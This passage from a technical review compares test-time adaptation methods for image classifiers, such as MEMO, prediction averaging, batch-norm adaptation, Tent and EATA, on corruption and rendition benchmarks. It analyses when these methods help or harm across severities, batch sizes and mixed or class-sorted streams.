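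A fair comparison would test MEMO against prediction averaging with the same adapted statistics, but no one seems to have published results for that combination. The closest method is AugBN, in which Khurana and colleagues measure statistics on augmented copies but predict on the original image alone.

If the effects of averaging and new statistics simply add up, MEMO and the missing control would share the statistics gain, and they could be roughly compared using the "averaging alone" column and the last column. On ImageNet-C, MEMO would still be ahead on every network, by about 3 points on the ResNet-50s and 11 on the transformer. On ImageNet-R, averaging would be ahead by 0.3 points on the ordinary ResNet-50 and by 0.2 on the one trained with DeepAugment and AugMix. MEMO would lead by 1.4 points on the third ResNet-50 and by 4.0 on the transformer.

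The assumption that the two gains add could easily be wrong. If averaging and new statistics correct many of the same images, the combined gain is smaller than the sum, and MEMO's real lead is larger than this estimate. New statistics could also make the copies easier to classify, which would favour averaging. I put little weight on the exact numbers, but they are enough to make the ImageNet-R result for ordinary ResNets an open question.

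The control would take little compute because it needs no gradients. Running it requires choosing whether to measure the statistics on the original image, on each copy separately, or on all the copies together. Pooling the copies would give a less noisy estimate, but the statistics would come from images that AugMix has altered.

Averaging omits MEMO's gradient step, but this doesn't save much time. With 64 copies on a ResNet-50, Zhang and colleagues measured 0.77 seconds per image for averaging and 0.97 for MEMO. Single-image batch-norm adaptation took 0.025 seconds. Most of the time for averaging and MEMO went into making the copies one after another on the processor. With four copies, averaging took 0.06 seconds and MEMO 0.10.

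### A comparison without batch normalisation

The CIFAR-10 experiments in the same paper avoid the problem, because their ResNet-26 has no batch-normalisation layers. Zhang and colleagues took its design from *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2019), which uses group normalisation because batch statistics from a single image are too inaccurate. With no statistics to adapt, averaging and MEMO differ only in the weight update and in which image they finally classify. These are the errors in percent:

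| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 9.2 | 18.4 | 22.5 |
| Prediction averaging | 7.3 | 14.8 | 19.9 |
| MEMO | 7.3 | 14.7 | 19.6 |

Averaging gives nearly all of MEMO's improvement. The 0.3-point difference on CIFAR-10-C is small enough that repeated runs with fresh random copies would be useful, but Zhang and colleagues give a single figure for each method. Test-time training reduced the error of its own specially trained network from 22.8% to 21.5% on CIFAR-10-C, half the gain that averaging gave on a network with ordinary training.

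Averaging over AugMix copies helped on corrupted CIFAR images and hurt on corrupted ImageNet images. The two experiments differ in their networks, image sizes, number of classes, and mix of easy and hard conditions. Whether averaging helps on one corruption benchmark is evidently a poor guide to whether it will help on another.

The statistics seem to matter even more for methods that work on batches than for MEMO. *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) tested several adaptation methods with the training-time statistics kept fixed and only the scales and shifts updated. Performance on CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C at severity 3 dropped by roughly 15% to 50%, which eliminated the benefit of adapting. But the test kept the learning rate and all other settings from the normal runs. Gradient steps that are safe with corrected statistics may be too large without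 them, so the drop probably overstates how much of the normal gain comes from the statistics alone.

### Averaging and MEMO on ImageNet-A

ImageNet-A, the set of uncorrupted photographs that fooled ResNet-50s, is where averaging does best. Zhang and colleagues also tested two larger ResNeXt-101 networks there, one trained on ImageNet alone and one pretrained on billions of Instagram images. The table gives errors in percent:

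| Source model | No averaging or adaptation | Averaging | MEMO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 100.0 | **98.4** | 99.1 |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment and AugMix | 96.1 | **93.5** | 94.8 |
| ResNet-50, moment exchange and CutMix | 91.9 | 89.5 | **89.0** |
| RVT\*-small | 73.9 | **68.9** | 69.8 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 90.0 | **83.2** | 84.3 |
| ResNeXt-101, Instagram pretraining | 54.9 | 49.1 | **43.2** |

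Averaging is more accurate than MEMO on four of the six networks, by about a percentage point each time. On the ordinary ResNet-50, averaging gets about 120 of 7,500 images right and MEMO about 70, a difference that shouldn't decide which method to use. The plain ResNeXt-101 and the transformer provide better evidence because they were not used to select ImageNet-A's photographs.

MEMO's largest lead, 5.9 points, is on the Instagram-pretrained network. New batch-norm statistics can't be the reason, because Zhang and colleagues ran MEMO without single-image batch-norm adaptation after it raised this network's error from 54.9% to 58.9%. Like the CIFAR experiment, this comparison isolates the effect of the weight update, which is large here. They suggest that MEMO may combine well with large-scale pretraining. The evidence comes from one network and one benchmark, but it is a little more convincing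 because they reused the transformer's settings without tuning them for the ResNeXts.

The batch methods, batch-norm adaptation and Tent, made all three specially trained networks worse on ImageNet-A, whose photographs share no corruption. The largest decline was 8.2 points, for online Tent on the transformer.

### Why another study found a gain on ImageNet-C

Molchanov and colleagues reported that averaging improved a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, while Zhang and colleagues found that it made every network worse. The experiments have little in common beyond the benchmark and the general type of network:

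| | Molchanov and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training of the ResNet-50 | AugMix and RandAugment | Standard |
| Test-time copies | Crops and flips, followed by strong colour and geometric operations | AugMix |
| Choice of transformations | Greedy search on labelled clean photographs | Random, no search |
| Number of copies | 20 | 64 |
| mCE without averaging | 68.7 | 76.7 |
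| mCE with averaging | 67.3 | 77.9 |

The training can't be the whole explanation. Zhang and colleagues' network with DeepAugment and AugMix was trained on AugMix images throughout, and averaging over AugMix copies still made its results 1.6 points worse.

Selection looks more important. When Molchanov and colleagues averaged over random crops and flips, with no search, their own ResNet-50 got worse too. Across the two papers, averaging over unselected copies raised the mCE on five networks and lowered it on none. The only gain on ImageNet-C came from a policy chosen with labels. Even with that policy, averaging over five copies gave an mCE of 69.9, worse than no averaging, and it took ten copies to reach 67.5.

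The effect of the search is still hard to separate from the effect of the transformations. The search could choose contrast and brightness changes, which AugMix leaves out, and could set the strength of the crop that began every copy. Comparing the searched policy with random copies from the same pool of candidates would show how much the search contributed. Molchanov and colleagues ran a similar comparison on the CIFAR benchmarks, where random operations at one tuned strength gave much of the benefit, but they don't report one for ImageNet-C.

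Both results can therefore be right. Averaging can help a heavily augmented network on ImageNet-C if the transformations are first selected using labelled clean images. But the evidence gives no reason to expect a gain from using an off-the-shelf augmentation with a downloaded model.

### A benchmark of 13 adaptation methods

The MEMO paper's authors were testing their own method, so an independent measurement is useful. Yu, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Test-Time Adaptation against Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, ran 13 methods in one code base, with the same source models, the same image order and a common procedure for choosing settings. For ImageNet-C they used a standard ResNet-50. Their scores are accuracies in percent at severity 5, so higher is better:

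| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 56.5 | 53.6 | 18.2 |
| Single-image batch-norm adaptation | 69.7 | 55.4 | 24.1 |
| MEMO | 69.0 | 59.1 | 24.8 |
| Batch-norm adaptation, 64 images | 79.0 | 63.9 | 31.7 |
| The same, mixed with stored statistics | 79.1 | 64.8 | 33.7 |
| Tent, online | 79.8 | 68.3 | 43.8 |
| SAR, online | 82.0 | 68.4 | 45.9 |
| EATA, online | 81.5 | 68.7 | 48.3 |

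EATA also minimises entropy online. It skips unreliable images, as SAR does, and also penalises weights that move far from their original values.

The benchmark results support the interpretation of MEMO given above. On ImageNet-C, MEMO's update improves on single-image statistics by only 0.7 points. It adds 3.7 points on CIFAR-100-C and loses 0.7 on CIFAR-10-C. The CIFAR networks here have batch normalisation, unlike the ResNet-26 in the MEMO paper. Yu and colleagues restricted the search for MEMO's settings because the method is slow, so better settings might raise its scores somewhat. They also tuned every method on Gaussian noise, which is one of the 15 test corruptions.

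Switching the batch-normalisation layers to statistics from a batch of 64 images raised ImageNet-C accuracy by 13.5 points, about twice MEMO's total gain.

The benchmark also covers two collections of pictures in different styles. Office-Home shows 65 kinds of everyday object in art, clip art, product pictures and ordinary photographs, and DomainNet126 shows 126 classes in clip art, paintings, photographs and sketches. Each test trains a network on one style and adapts it to another. MEMO lowered average accuracy from 59.8% to 58.8% on Office-Home and from 56.7% to 55.3% on DomainNet126, in contrast to its consistent gains on ImageNet-R. Yu and colleagues chose the settings for each collection on a single pair of styles, and a step size that suits one pair may be wrong for the rest. Still, the results are a reason not to treat the ImageNet-R scores as evidence about unfamiliar styles in general.

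Yu and colleagues compare MEMO with other adaptation methods but include no averaging baseline, so their benchmark can't show whether averaging the model's predictions over MEMO's augmented copies of each image would have done as well.

### Repeated scores in recent papers

Papers from 2025 still report MEMO results on ImageNet-C, usually far below those of the online methods they propose. In *Adapt in the Wild*, a vision transformer adapted with MEMO averages 39.1% accuracy, while the paper's own online method, SAR², reaches 67.4% on a vision transformer in one of the test settings. *Ranked Entropy Minimization for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) also reports 39.1% for MEMO.

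The two papers' MEMO scores are within 0.2 points of each other on each of the 15 corruptions. The scores probably come from the same model and code, and perhaps the same run, so a reader shouldn't count them as independent confirmations. The 28-point gap between MEMO and SAR² is also a gap between a method that starts afresh with every image and one that learns from a long stream.

### Causal trimming

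A recent method uses augmented copies without averaging the predictions or taking a gradient step. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Adaptation by Causal Trimming*, start from the idea that whatever changes between copies of an image, such as its colours or background texture, is unlikely to determine its class. Their method, TACT, removes those features before classifying:

1. Make $n$ augmented copies of the test image and compute the feature vector that the network's last layer receives, for the original and for each copy.
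2. Use principal component analysis to find the $m$ perpendicular directions $e_1, \dots, e_m$ along which these vectors vary most.
3. Remove those directions from the original's feature vector $z$:
$$\hat{z} = z - \sum_{i=1}^{m}(z\cdot e_i)\,e_i.$$
4. Remove them from each class's weight vector as well, and average the trimmed weights over all the images so far.
5. Score each class by the product of $\hat{z}$ and its averaged weights.

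Trimming can change the model's answer. Suppose a picture's features are $(2, 1)$, with weights of $(0.2, 1.0)$ for "lighthouse" and $(1.0, 0.2)$ for "water tower". The scores are 1.4 and 2.2, so the model answers "water tower". If the copies differ mainly in the first feature, trimming sets it to zero. The scores become 1.0 and 0.2, so the answer changes to "lighthouse". If the picture actually shows a water tower, trimming has removed the evidence for the right answer.

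When Liu and colleagues used general-purpose augmentations on microscope images of possible tumours, removing the first direction made the results worse. They suspect that the first direction contained information about the class, and starting from the second improved the results.

On ImageNet-R, with a vision transformer (ViT-B/32), the accuracies were:

| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Source model | 41.8 |
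| Tent | 42.1 |
| SAR | 42.6 |
| TACT | 43.6 |
| SHOT | 48.8 |
| TACT with gradient updates | 48.8 |

SHOT updates the whole network below the classifier, using a loss that rewards confident predictions spread over many classes. TACT is slightly more accurate than Tent. The version of TACT with gradient updates uses SHOT's loss and does no better than SHOT. TACT's accuracy hardly depends on the batch size. It was 43.5% with one image per batch, although the averaged class weights carry over from earlier images. On a larger transformer, accuracy rose from 44.1% to 45.6%.

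Scores varied with the choice of augmentation. Changing only the colours gave 41.8%, no better than the source model, while two standard collections of image operations gave 43.3% and 43.6%. Liu and colleagues chose each method's settings by its results on the test data, which makes the comparison fair but all the scores optimistic. They recommend at least 128 copies. On a small set of bird recordings, that many copies made TACT about 15 times slower than T3A, which adjusts only the classifier.

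Liu and colleagues don't report an obvious baseline, which is to average the predictions over all those copies. In the MEMO paper, averaging over 64 copies improved four other networks on ImageNet-R by 1.8 to 3.3 points. TACT's gain on ViT-B/32 is also about 1.8 points, so it is unclear whether trimming the features does anything that averaging would not.

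## How severity and type of corruption change the outcome

A method that lowers the average error on a benchmark can still raise the error under some conditions. CIFAR-10-C has 75 conditions, one for each corruption at each severity, with 10,000 images in each. Zhang and colleagues list their ResNet-26's error on every condition. Prediction averaging lowered the overall error but raised it on nine conditions, all at severity 3 or above.

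### Averaging and MEMO on individual corruptions

These are the errors in percent for three of the corruptions:

| Corruption | Method | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | Source model | 9.2 | 9.7 | 11.5 | 14.8 | 24.1 |
| | Averaging | 7.3 | 8.5 | 11.3 | 15.4 | 28.3 |
| | MEMO | 7.4 | 8.4 | 10.8 | 14.7 | 26.4 |
| Contrast | Source model | 9.6 | 11.6 | 13.6 | 16.8 | 29.7 |
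| | Averaging | 7.7 | 10.0 | 12.5 | 16.8 | 32.9 |
| | MEMO | 7.5 | 9.6 | 11.7 | 15.2 | 28.3 |
| Gaussian noise | Source model | 20.8 | 30.1 | 40.0 | 43.8 | 48.4 |
| | Averaging | 15.8 | 25.3 | 34.3 | 39.5 | 43.4 |
| | MEMO | 16.1 | 25.3 | 34.4 | 39.7 | 43.5 |

On the mildest defocus blur, averaging removes about a fifth of the source model's errors. The benefit is almost gone by severity 3, and at severity 5 averaging gets 420 more images wrong than the source model. MEMO loses its benefit slightly later. It matches the source model's error at severity 4 and exceeds it by 2.3 points at severity 5, so its weight update reduces the harm but doesn't prevent it.

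On low-contrast images, MEMO improves on the source model at every severity, while averaging makes no difference at severity 4 and makes results worse at severity 5. A high source error does not mean that averaging will fail, however. At severity 5, the source model makes twice as many errors on Gaussian noise as on defocus blur, yet averaging still lowers the error on noise by five points.

Averaging does harm only on severe contrast, on motion and zoom blur at severity 3 and above, and on defocus blur at severity 4 and above. MEMO does worse than the source model on five conditions, all of them severe defocus, motion or zoom blur. Unlike the other blurs, frosted-glass blur benefits from averaging at every severity, with error falling by at least three points. Severity is only a rough guide to difficulty, since the source model makes fewer errors on frosted-glass blur at severity 3 (37.3%)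 than at severity 1 (38.9%).

On CIFAR-10-C, MEMO has a lower mean error than prediction averaging but does not do better on every corruption, although Zhang and colleagues write that it "consistently improves test error" across all corruption types. MEMO's error is lower on 47 conditions, the same on 12 and higher on 16. Thirteen of those 16 are noise conditions, and MEMO does not beat averaging on any noise condition. The differences on noise are at most 0.4 points, or 40 images, so the two methods are best treated as tied on noise.

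About three quarters of MEMO's total lead over averaging comes from contrast and defocus, motion and zoom blur, the four corruptions on which averaging can make predictions worse. On the other eleven, its lead is about 0.1 points. One likely reason is that MEMO classifies the unaugmented image, so a badly degraded copy affects the answer only through the weight update.

### Batch-norm adaptation and Tent on all 75 conditions

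Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, tested batch-norm adaptation, Tent and their own reimplementation of EATA on the same 75 conditions. Their source model was a WideResNet-28-10, a 28-layer residual network with many more channels than usual, trained on clean CIFAR-10 images. Every method received the same batches of 200 images and used only the current batch's statistics. Each method restarted from the source model for each condition, and within a condition Tent and EATA kept their weight changes from one batch to the next.

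Mean accuracy rose by 12.2 points with batch-norm adaptation, 12.3 with EATA and 13.3 with Tent. The gains were largest where the source model was least accurate. On impulse noise at severity 5, the hardest condition, accuracy rose from 27.1% to 63.7% with batch-norm adaptation alone and to 67.0% with Tent.

*Improving Test-Time Adaptation via Shift-agnostic Weight Regularization and Nearest Source Prototypes* (2022) reports an average error of 18.58% for Tent at severity 5 on the same type of network, which exactly matches Guha Majumdar and Saha's 81.42% accuracy. Both results probably come from the same trained weights. If so, the match is a good check on the code but doesn't show that the results hold for another model.

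Tent, batch-norm adaptation and EATA all lowered accuracy on six conditions: brightness at severities 1 to 3, and fog, contrast and defocus blur at severity 1. Batch-norm adaptation and EATA also lowered it on a seventh, fog at severity 2. The source model was already at least 90% accurate on these images, so there was little to correct.

The losses were small. On the mildest brightness change, Tent lost 1.14 points and batch-norm adaptation lost 0.79. The new batch-norm statistics therefore account for about 70% of Tent's loss on this condition, and removing the gradient step would not have prevented most of it. Guha Majumdar and Saha, however, regard the new statistics as the safer part of the procedure and suggest that entropy minimisation overshoots when predictions are already good.

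Guha Majumdar and Saha also decline to rank the three methods, because the confidence intervals for their mean gains overlap. Those intervals mostly reflect how much the 75 conditions differ. They tested every method on the same conditions, so a test of the difference between two methods on each condition would be more informative. Tent has higher mean accuracy than batch-norm adaptation at every severity, by 0.5 points at severity 1 and 1.9 at severity 5.

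#### The EATA result

EATA's accuracy differed from that of batch-norm adaptation by only 0.09 points on average. Guha Majumdar and Saha infer from this that filtering out unreliable images can leave too few to adapt on. A more likely cause is the similarity threshold in the other filter, which removes redundant images. That filter discards any image whose predicted probabilities have a cosine similarity above 0.05 with the running average of earlier predictions.

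Suppose that running average is spread evenly over the ten classes, as one would expect when the classes are equally common. For a prediction $p$, the cosine similarity is then

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{10}\,\lVert p\rVert} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\sqrt{10}} \approx 0.32,$$

because the length $\lVert p\rVert$ of a list of probabilities is at most 1. Every possible prediction is above the limit of 0.05, so the filter would discard nearly every image after the first batch. The near match with batch-norm adaptation therefore says little about EATA. In the benchmark by Yu and colleagues, EATA was 2.5 points more accurate than batch-norm adaptation on CIFAR-10-C.

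#### Batch size and a longer stream

To study batch size, Guha Majumdar and Saha used six of the corruptions at severities 3 and 5. The source model's mean accuracy on these was 68.5%, and the adapted accuracies in percent were:

| Images per batch | Batch-norm adaptation | Tent | EATA, as reimplemented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 82.3 | 83.8 | 82.3 |
| 128 | 83.4 | 85.1 | 83.4 |
| 512 | 83.6 | 84.8 | 83.8 |

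Batch-norm adaptation improved with larger batches in all 12 combinations of corruption and severity, but Tent did best with batches of 128 images in seven of the 12. Tent takes one step per batch, so 10,000 images give it about 310 steps with batches of 32 and about 20 with batches of 512. Larger batches improve the statistics but leave Tent fewer updates. Guha Majumdar and Saha suggest that this trade-off may explain Tent's results. Testing this would require varying the number of steps while keeping the batch size fixed.

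They also ran each method on a stream of 256 batches at severity 5, changing the corruption every 32 batches and never resetting the model. Gaussian noise and motion blur each appeared twice, with 160 batches of other corruptions in between. No method showed a lasting decline. Tent's accuracy on Gaussian noise rose from 74.4% the first time to 76.4% the second, and its accuracy on motion blur hardly changed.

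This is weaker evidence of stability than it looks. Batch-norm adaptation keeps nothing from earlier batches, so it can't deteriorate over a stream, and EATA was barely adapting. Batch-norm adaptation also scored exactly 72.46% both times Gaussian noise appeared, which suggests that the stream repeated the same images, so some of Tent's improvement may come from having already adapted to them. Other studies have found collapse in longer or less orderly streams.

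### The two patterns side by side

The results of the two studies can be compared as reductions in error, in percentage points. A positive number is an improvement on that study's own source model, averaged over the 15 corruptions:

| Severity | Averaging, ResNet-26 | MEMO, ResNet-26 | Batch-norm adaptation, WideResNet | Tent, WideResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 7.0 | 7.8 |
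| 3 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 11.6 | 12.6 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 15.7 | 17.2 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 23.1 | 24.9 |

The mean gain from averaging is nearly constant across severities, because larger gains on severe noise offset losses on severe blur. But averaging reduces the source model's errors by 18% at severity 1 and by only 7% at severity 5. For batch-norm adaptation, the reduction rises from 26% to 53%.

The type of corruption matters as well. Averaged over the five severities, the gains were:

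| Corruptions | Averaging, ResNet-26 | Batch-norm adaptation, WideResNet | Tent, WideResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 5.3 | 25.9 | 28.0 |
| Blur | 0.6 | 14.4 | 15.4 |
| Weather | 2.8 | 4.6 | 5.1 |
| Digital | 2.6 | 7.3 | 8.4 |

Both kinds of method help most with noise. They differ on blur, where averaging brings its smallest gain and new statistics bring their second largest.

The difference in size between the columns is partly due to the networks, not just the methods. The WideResNet relies on stored statistics, which can be badly wrong under severe corruption, while the group-normalised ResNet-26 has none. Without adaptation, the WideResNet has a lower error than the ResNet-26 at severity 1 but a higher one at severity 5 (43.5% compared with 32.7%). Part of the WideResNet's large recovery with batch-norm adaptation therefore comes from fixing a weakness that the ResNet-26 doesn't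 have.

### ImageNet-C by severity

Khurana and colleagues give ImageNet-C results at each severity for a ResNet-50 with single-image batch-norm adaptation. The accuracies in percent are:

| Severity | Source model | Single-image batch-norm adaptation | AugBN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.0 | 63.4 | 63.6 |
| 2 | 52.2 | 54.6 | 54.8 |
| 3 | 42.9 | 42.7 | 46.3 |
| 4 | 30.9 | 34.9 | 35.0 |
| 5 | 20.5 | 24.5 | 25.0 |

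The gain from single-image statistics grows with severity from 1.4 to 4.0 points, except at severity 3. The severity 3 result looks like a mistake in the published table, because the two methods are 3.6 points apart there but within half a point of each other at every other severity. On CIFAR-10-C, the gain rises steadily from 0.8 to 3.7 points.

Single-image statistics again reduce accuracy mainly in mild conditions, though not on the same corruptions as in Guha Majumdar and Saha's study. At severity 1, they slightly reduce ImageNet-C accuracy on brightness, JPEG compression, Gaussian noise and shot noise. At severity 5, they reduce it only on JPEG compression, and accuracy on motion blur rises from 7.2% to 15.5%.

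*Dual-Path Adversarial Lifting for Domain Shift Correction in Online Test-time Adaptation* (2024) reports Tent's results on ImageNet-C at severity 3 with a much stronger source model. Mean accuracy rose from 69.2% to 74.2%, with gains on all 15 corruptions. The largest gain was 15.5 points on glass blur, where the source model did worst, and the smallest was 1.5 points on brightness, where it did best. Accuracy on noise, the category with the largest gains on CIFAR-10-C, rose by only about two points because this model already classified more than 71% of the noisy images correctly. The amount by which a corruption lowers a particular model's accuracy seems to predict the gain better than the type of corruption does.

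There is less evidence on averaging. Khurana and colleagues report its ImageNet-C results only at severity 5, where it had no effect. Zhang and colleagues include data files with their paper that give their ImageNet-C results for each condition, so readers can check, without running a model, whether averaging also changes from helpful to harmful there.

### A possible explanation for the reversal

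Averaging may become harmful as severity rises because of lost detail, which was also suggested earlier as a reason for its poor results on ImageNet-C. A small rotation or a reduction in colour levels does little damage to a sharp picture, but it may erase the last visible edges of a blurred or low-contrast one. New statistics may help more at higher severity because a stronger corruption moves the network's activations further, and a batch shows the part of that change common to all its images. Zhang and colleagues also note that a batch carries a good deal of information about the specific corruption. No experiment described here tests the two ideas together, so the explanation is a hypothesis.

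Nado and colleagues measured how far a ResNet-20's last-hidden-layer activations on corrupted images were from those on training images. Stronger corruptions tended to move the activations further, and predictions got worse as the distance grew. Re-estimating the batch-normalization statistics brought the activations closer to the training range and improved the predictions.

The error formula that Schneider and colleagues derived for one channel also predicts harm under mild corruption. Keeping the stored mean gives a squared error of $(\mu_s-\mu_t)^2$, while replacing it with the mean of $n$ images gives $\sigma_t^2/n$. Replacement is better only if

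$$\frac{|\mu_s-\mu_t|}{\sigma_t} > \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

With 200 images, the corruption has to move the mean by more than about 0.07 standard deviations. A slight brightness change may move the mean of many channels by less than that. Some of the loss could also be due to Burns and Steinhardt's explanation, that the stored statistics come from augmented training images.

A batch isn't strictly necessary, however, since Khurana and colleagues' smaller gains from single images also grew with severity.

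The part about augmentation has more trouble with noise. Severe noise also destroys information, yet averaging helps there. The blurring effect of AugMix's overlaid, shifted versions might explain the difference: it adds to the damage on an already blurred image, but on a noisy one it can cancel some of the noise. Take the earlier example of a copy made from 30% original image and chains weighted 35%, 21% and 14%. If the chains shift the picture enough that the noise in the four parts is unrelated, its standard deviation falls to

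$$\sqrt{0.30^2+0.35^2+0.21^2+0.14^2} \approx 0.53$$

of its original value. Colour operations don't shift anything, so the real reduction would usually be smaller.

If this is right, the reversal depends on which transformations are used, and altering a degraded image need not cause it. Enomoto, Busto and Eda (2022), in *Dynamic Test-Time Augmentation via Differentiable Functions*, provide some evidence that suitable alterations can make an image easier to classify. They trained a second network to choose the strengths of many operations for each image, including sharpening, contrast changes and filters that remove fine or coarse detail, and to blend the results into one picture for the unchanged classifier. This raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on distorted ImageNet images by 5.3 points with almost no loss on clean ones. However, their method needs labelled images for training, one of its operations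 is itself a neural network that restores images, and it classifies one blended picture instead of averaging predictions. The result therefore does not show that ordinary averaging would benefit.

Mirror flips discard no detail, so they can be used to test, with little compute, whether lost information causes the reversal. If it does, averaging over an image and its mirror image should not become harmful as defocus blur gets stronger, but averaging over AugMix copies should. Running both kinds of averaging and batch-norm adaptation on the same batch-normalised network would also remove the difference in source models that complicates the present comparison.

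## Failures caused by small batches, mixed corruptions and long streams

Most of the adaptation results so far come from favourable conditions, with batches of 64 or more images that all have the same corruption and with their classes shuffled. *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) measured what happens when each condition fails. It also introduced SAR, the online entropy method from the earlier comparisons.

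The experiments compared a ResNet-50 with batch normalisation, a ResNet-50 with group normalisation and a vision transformer with layer normalisation. Group and layer normalisation compute their means and variances from one image at a time, so other images in the batch can't affect them. The table gives accuracy in percent on ImageNet-C at severity 5. The rows for SAR², an extension of SAR, come from *Adapt in the Wild*.

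| Source model | Method | One image per batch | Corruptions mixed | Images sorted by class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, batch norm | None | 18.0 | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| | MEMO | 23.9 | 23.9 | 24.0 |
| | Tent | 0.1 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| | EATA | 0.1 | 26.8 | 0.9 |
| ResNet-50, group norm | None | 30.6 | 30.6 | 30.6 |
| | MEMO | 31.2 | 31.2 | 31.3 |
| | Tent | 21.5 | 13.4 | 22.0 |
| | EATA | 36.5 | 38.1 | 31.6 |
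| | SAR | 34.5 | 38.3 | 37.2 |
| | SAR² | 53.8 | 43.3 | 51.7 |
| Vision transformer | None | 29.9 | 29.9 | 29.9 |
| | MEMO | 39.1 | 39.1 | 39.1 |
| | Tent | 47.7 | 16.5 | 47.3 |
| | EATA | 46.6 | 55.7 | 49.9 |
| | SAR | 56.3 | 57.1 | 58.0 |
| | SAR² | 67.4 | 61.2 | 64.6 |

EATA has an advantage here, because it also uses 2,000 images from the original, uncorrupted distribution.

### Small batches

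Small batches make the measured statistics noisy, and a single image is the extreme case. With one image, a batch-normalisation layer gives every channel a mean of $\beta$ and a spread set by $\gamma$, whatever the image contains. The output therefore retains how each pattern is arranged across the image but not its overall strength.

Tent's 0.1% accuracy on the batch-normalised ResNet-50 is no better than guessing among 1,000 classes. The gradient steps are not the main cause, since Khurana and colleagues measured 0.3% on a ResNet-50 that used one image's statistics and took no gradient steps.

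On images with Gaussian noise, Tent's accuracy on the batch-normalised network dropped steeply with batches smaller than eight. Its accuracy on the transformer hardly depended on batch size: 47.7% with single images and 47.9% under ordinary conditions.

Mixing the stored statistics with the batch statistics, as single-image batch-norm adaptation does, prevents most of the damage from small batches. An operator can check whether batches are too small by classifying the same image in two different batches. If the batches are large enough, the two predictions should hardly differ.

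### Mixed corruptions

Suppose fog gives a channel a mean of 3, low contrast gives it a mean of $-1$, and the variance is 1 in both cases. A batch with equal numbers of each has a mean of 1 and a variance of $1 + 4 = 5$. After normalisation, the foggy images average $(3-1)/\sqrt{5} = 0.89$ and the low-contrast ones $-0.89$, when both should average 0. The standard deviation within each group is 0.45 instead of 1.

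These statistics do considerable harm. EATA also normalises with the batch's statistics, and it scored 26.8%, far below the 48.3% that Yu and colleagues measured for it with one corruption at a time, on a ResNet-50 with almost the same unadapted accuracy. But EATA still scored well above the source model, so the statistics don't account for Tent's 2.3%. Most of Tent's additional loss therefore comes from its weight updates. At severity 3, Tent didn't collapse on this network and scored 41.1%, slightly above the source model's 39.7%.

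One test for mixed batches is to regroup stored images by camera, weather or time of day and adapt the model to each group separately. Large changes in the predictions suggest that the mixed batches were poorly suited to adaptation.

Group and layer normalisation avoid averaging statistics across images, but all images still share the same weight updates. In *MoETTA*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) ran Tent separately on each of the 15 corruptions and compared the directions in which it moved a transformer's weights. The mean cosine similarity was 0.69, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. For one corruption, apparently fog, the similarity with the others was close to zero.

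A similarity of 0.69 is a moderate conflict. If every pair of corruptions had that similarity, their average direction would still have a similarity of about 0.84 with the direction for each corruption. Fan and colleagues also give a proof that conflict is inevitable, with an expected similarity near 0.5. But the proof assumes that the original and adapted weights are independent random draws, whereas adaptation starts from the original weights and changes them gradually.

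The MoETTA method gives most layer-normalisation layers several experts, which are alternative sets of adjustments to the layer's scales and shifts. A small router at each of these layers picks one expert for each image. The router and experts learn by minimising entropy on the more confident images, with a penalty that discourages sending most images to the same expert.

They tested it on the 15 corruptions mixed together and on two broader mixtures. One adds ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and a set of sketches, and the other also includes ordinary photographs. These are the accuracies in percent for a vision transformer:

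| Method | 15 corruptions | With renditions, sketches and ImageNet-A | With ordinary photographs as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 55.5 | 54.2 | 55.9 |
| SAR | 60.8 | 58.7 | 60.0 |
| Tent | 63.2 | 61.0 | 62.3 |
| EATA | 64.3 | 62.0 | 63.2 |
| MoETTA | 67.2 | 65.1 | 66.2 |

About 89% of the images in the first broader mixture still come from ImageNet-C, so its scores give little information about renditions or sketches.

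Tent improved this transformer by nearly eight points, while it ruined the one in the SAR experiments. The source model is much stronger here, and Fan and colleagues searched for each competing method's best learning rate using labels from the mixed stream. Doubling Tent's rate from 0.0005 to 0.001 lowered its accuracy from 63.1% to 53.6%. The accuracy of DeYO, an entropy method that filters images, fell from 63.9% to 34.1% when its rate rose tenfold. SAR stayed between 60.4% and 60.8% over a sixfold range of learning rates. An operator who has no labels for tuning the rate may therefore prefer SAR, despite its lower score in the table.

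### Streams sorted by class

As in Burns and Steinhardt's two-class example, statistics measured on a batch dominated by one class remove some of the evidence for that class.

Niu and colleagues measured the effect on ImageNet-C by favouring a different class at each of 1,000 steps and varying how strongly they favoured it. Tent's accuracy on the batch-normalised network fell as the imbalance grew. In the extreme case, with images sorted by class, EATA's accuracy was only 0.9%. EATA filters out unreliable images, but this can't help much when the normalisation has already removed the evidence for the class.

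Fully sorted classes are a worst case. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) tested a stream in which images of the same class tended to arrive close together. A batch-normalised ResNet-50 adapted with ETA, which is EATA without the penalty on changing weights, had an accuracy of 43.6% both with and without this clustering.

If the batch statistics obscure class information, the adapted model's predictions should scatter across classes. Class imbalance is therefore a likely cause of the failure when the source model assigns most of a batch to one class but the adapted model spreads the same batch over many.

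### How entropy minimisation collapses

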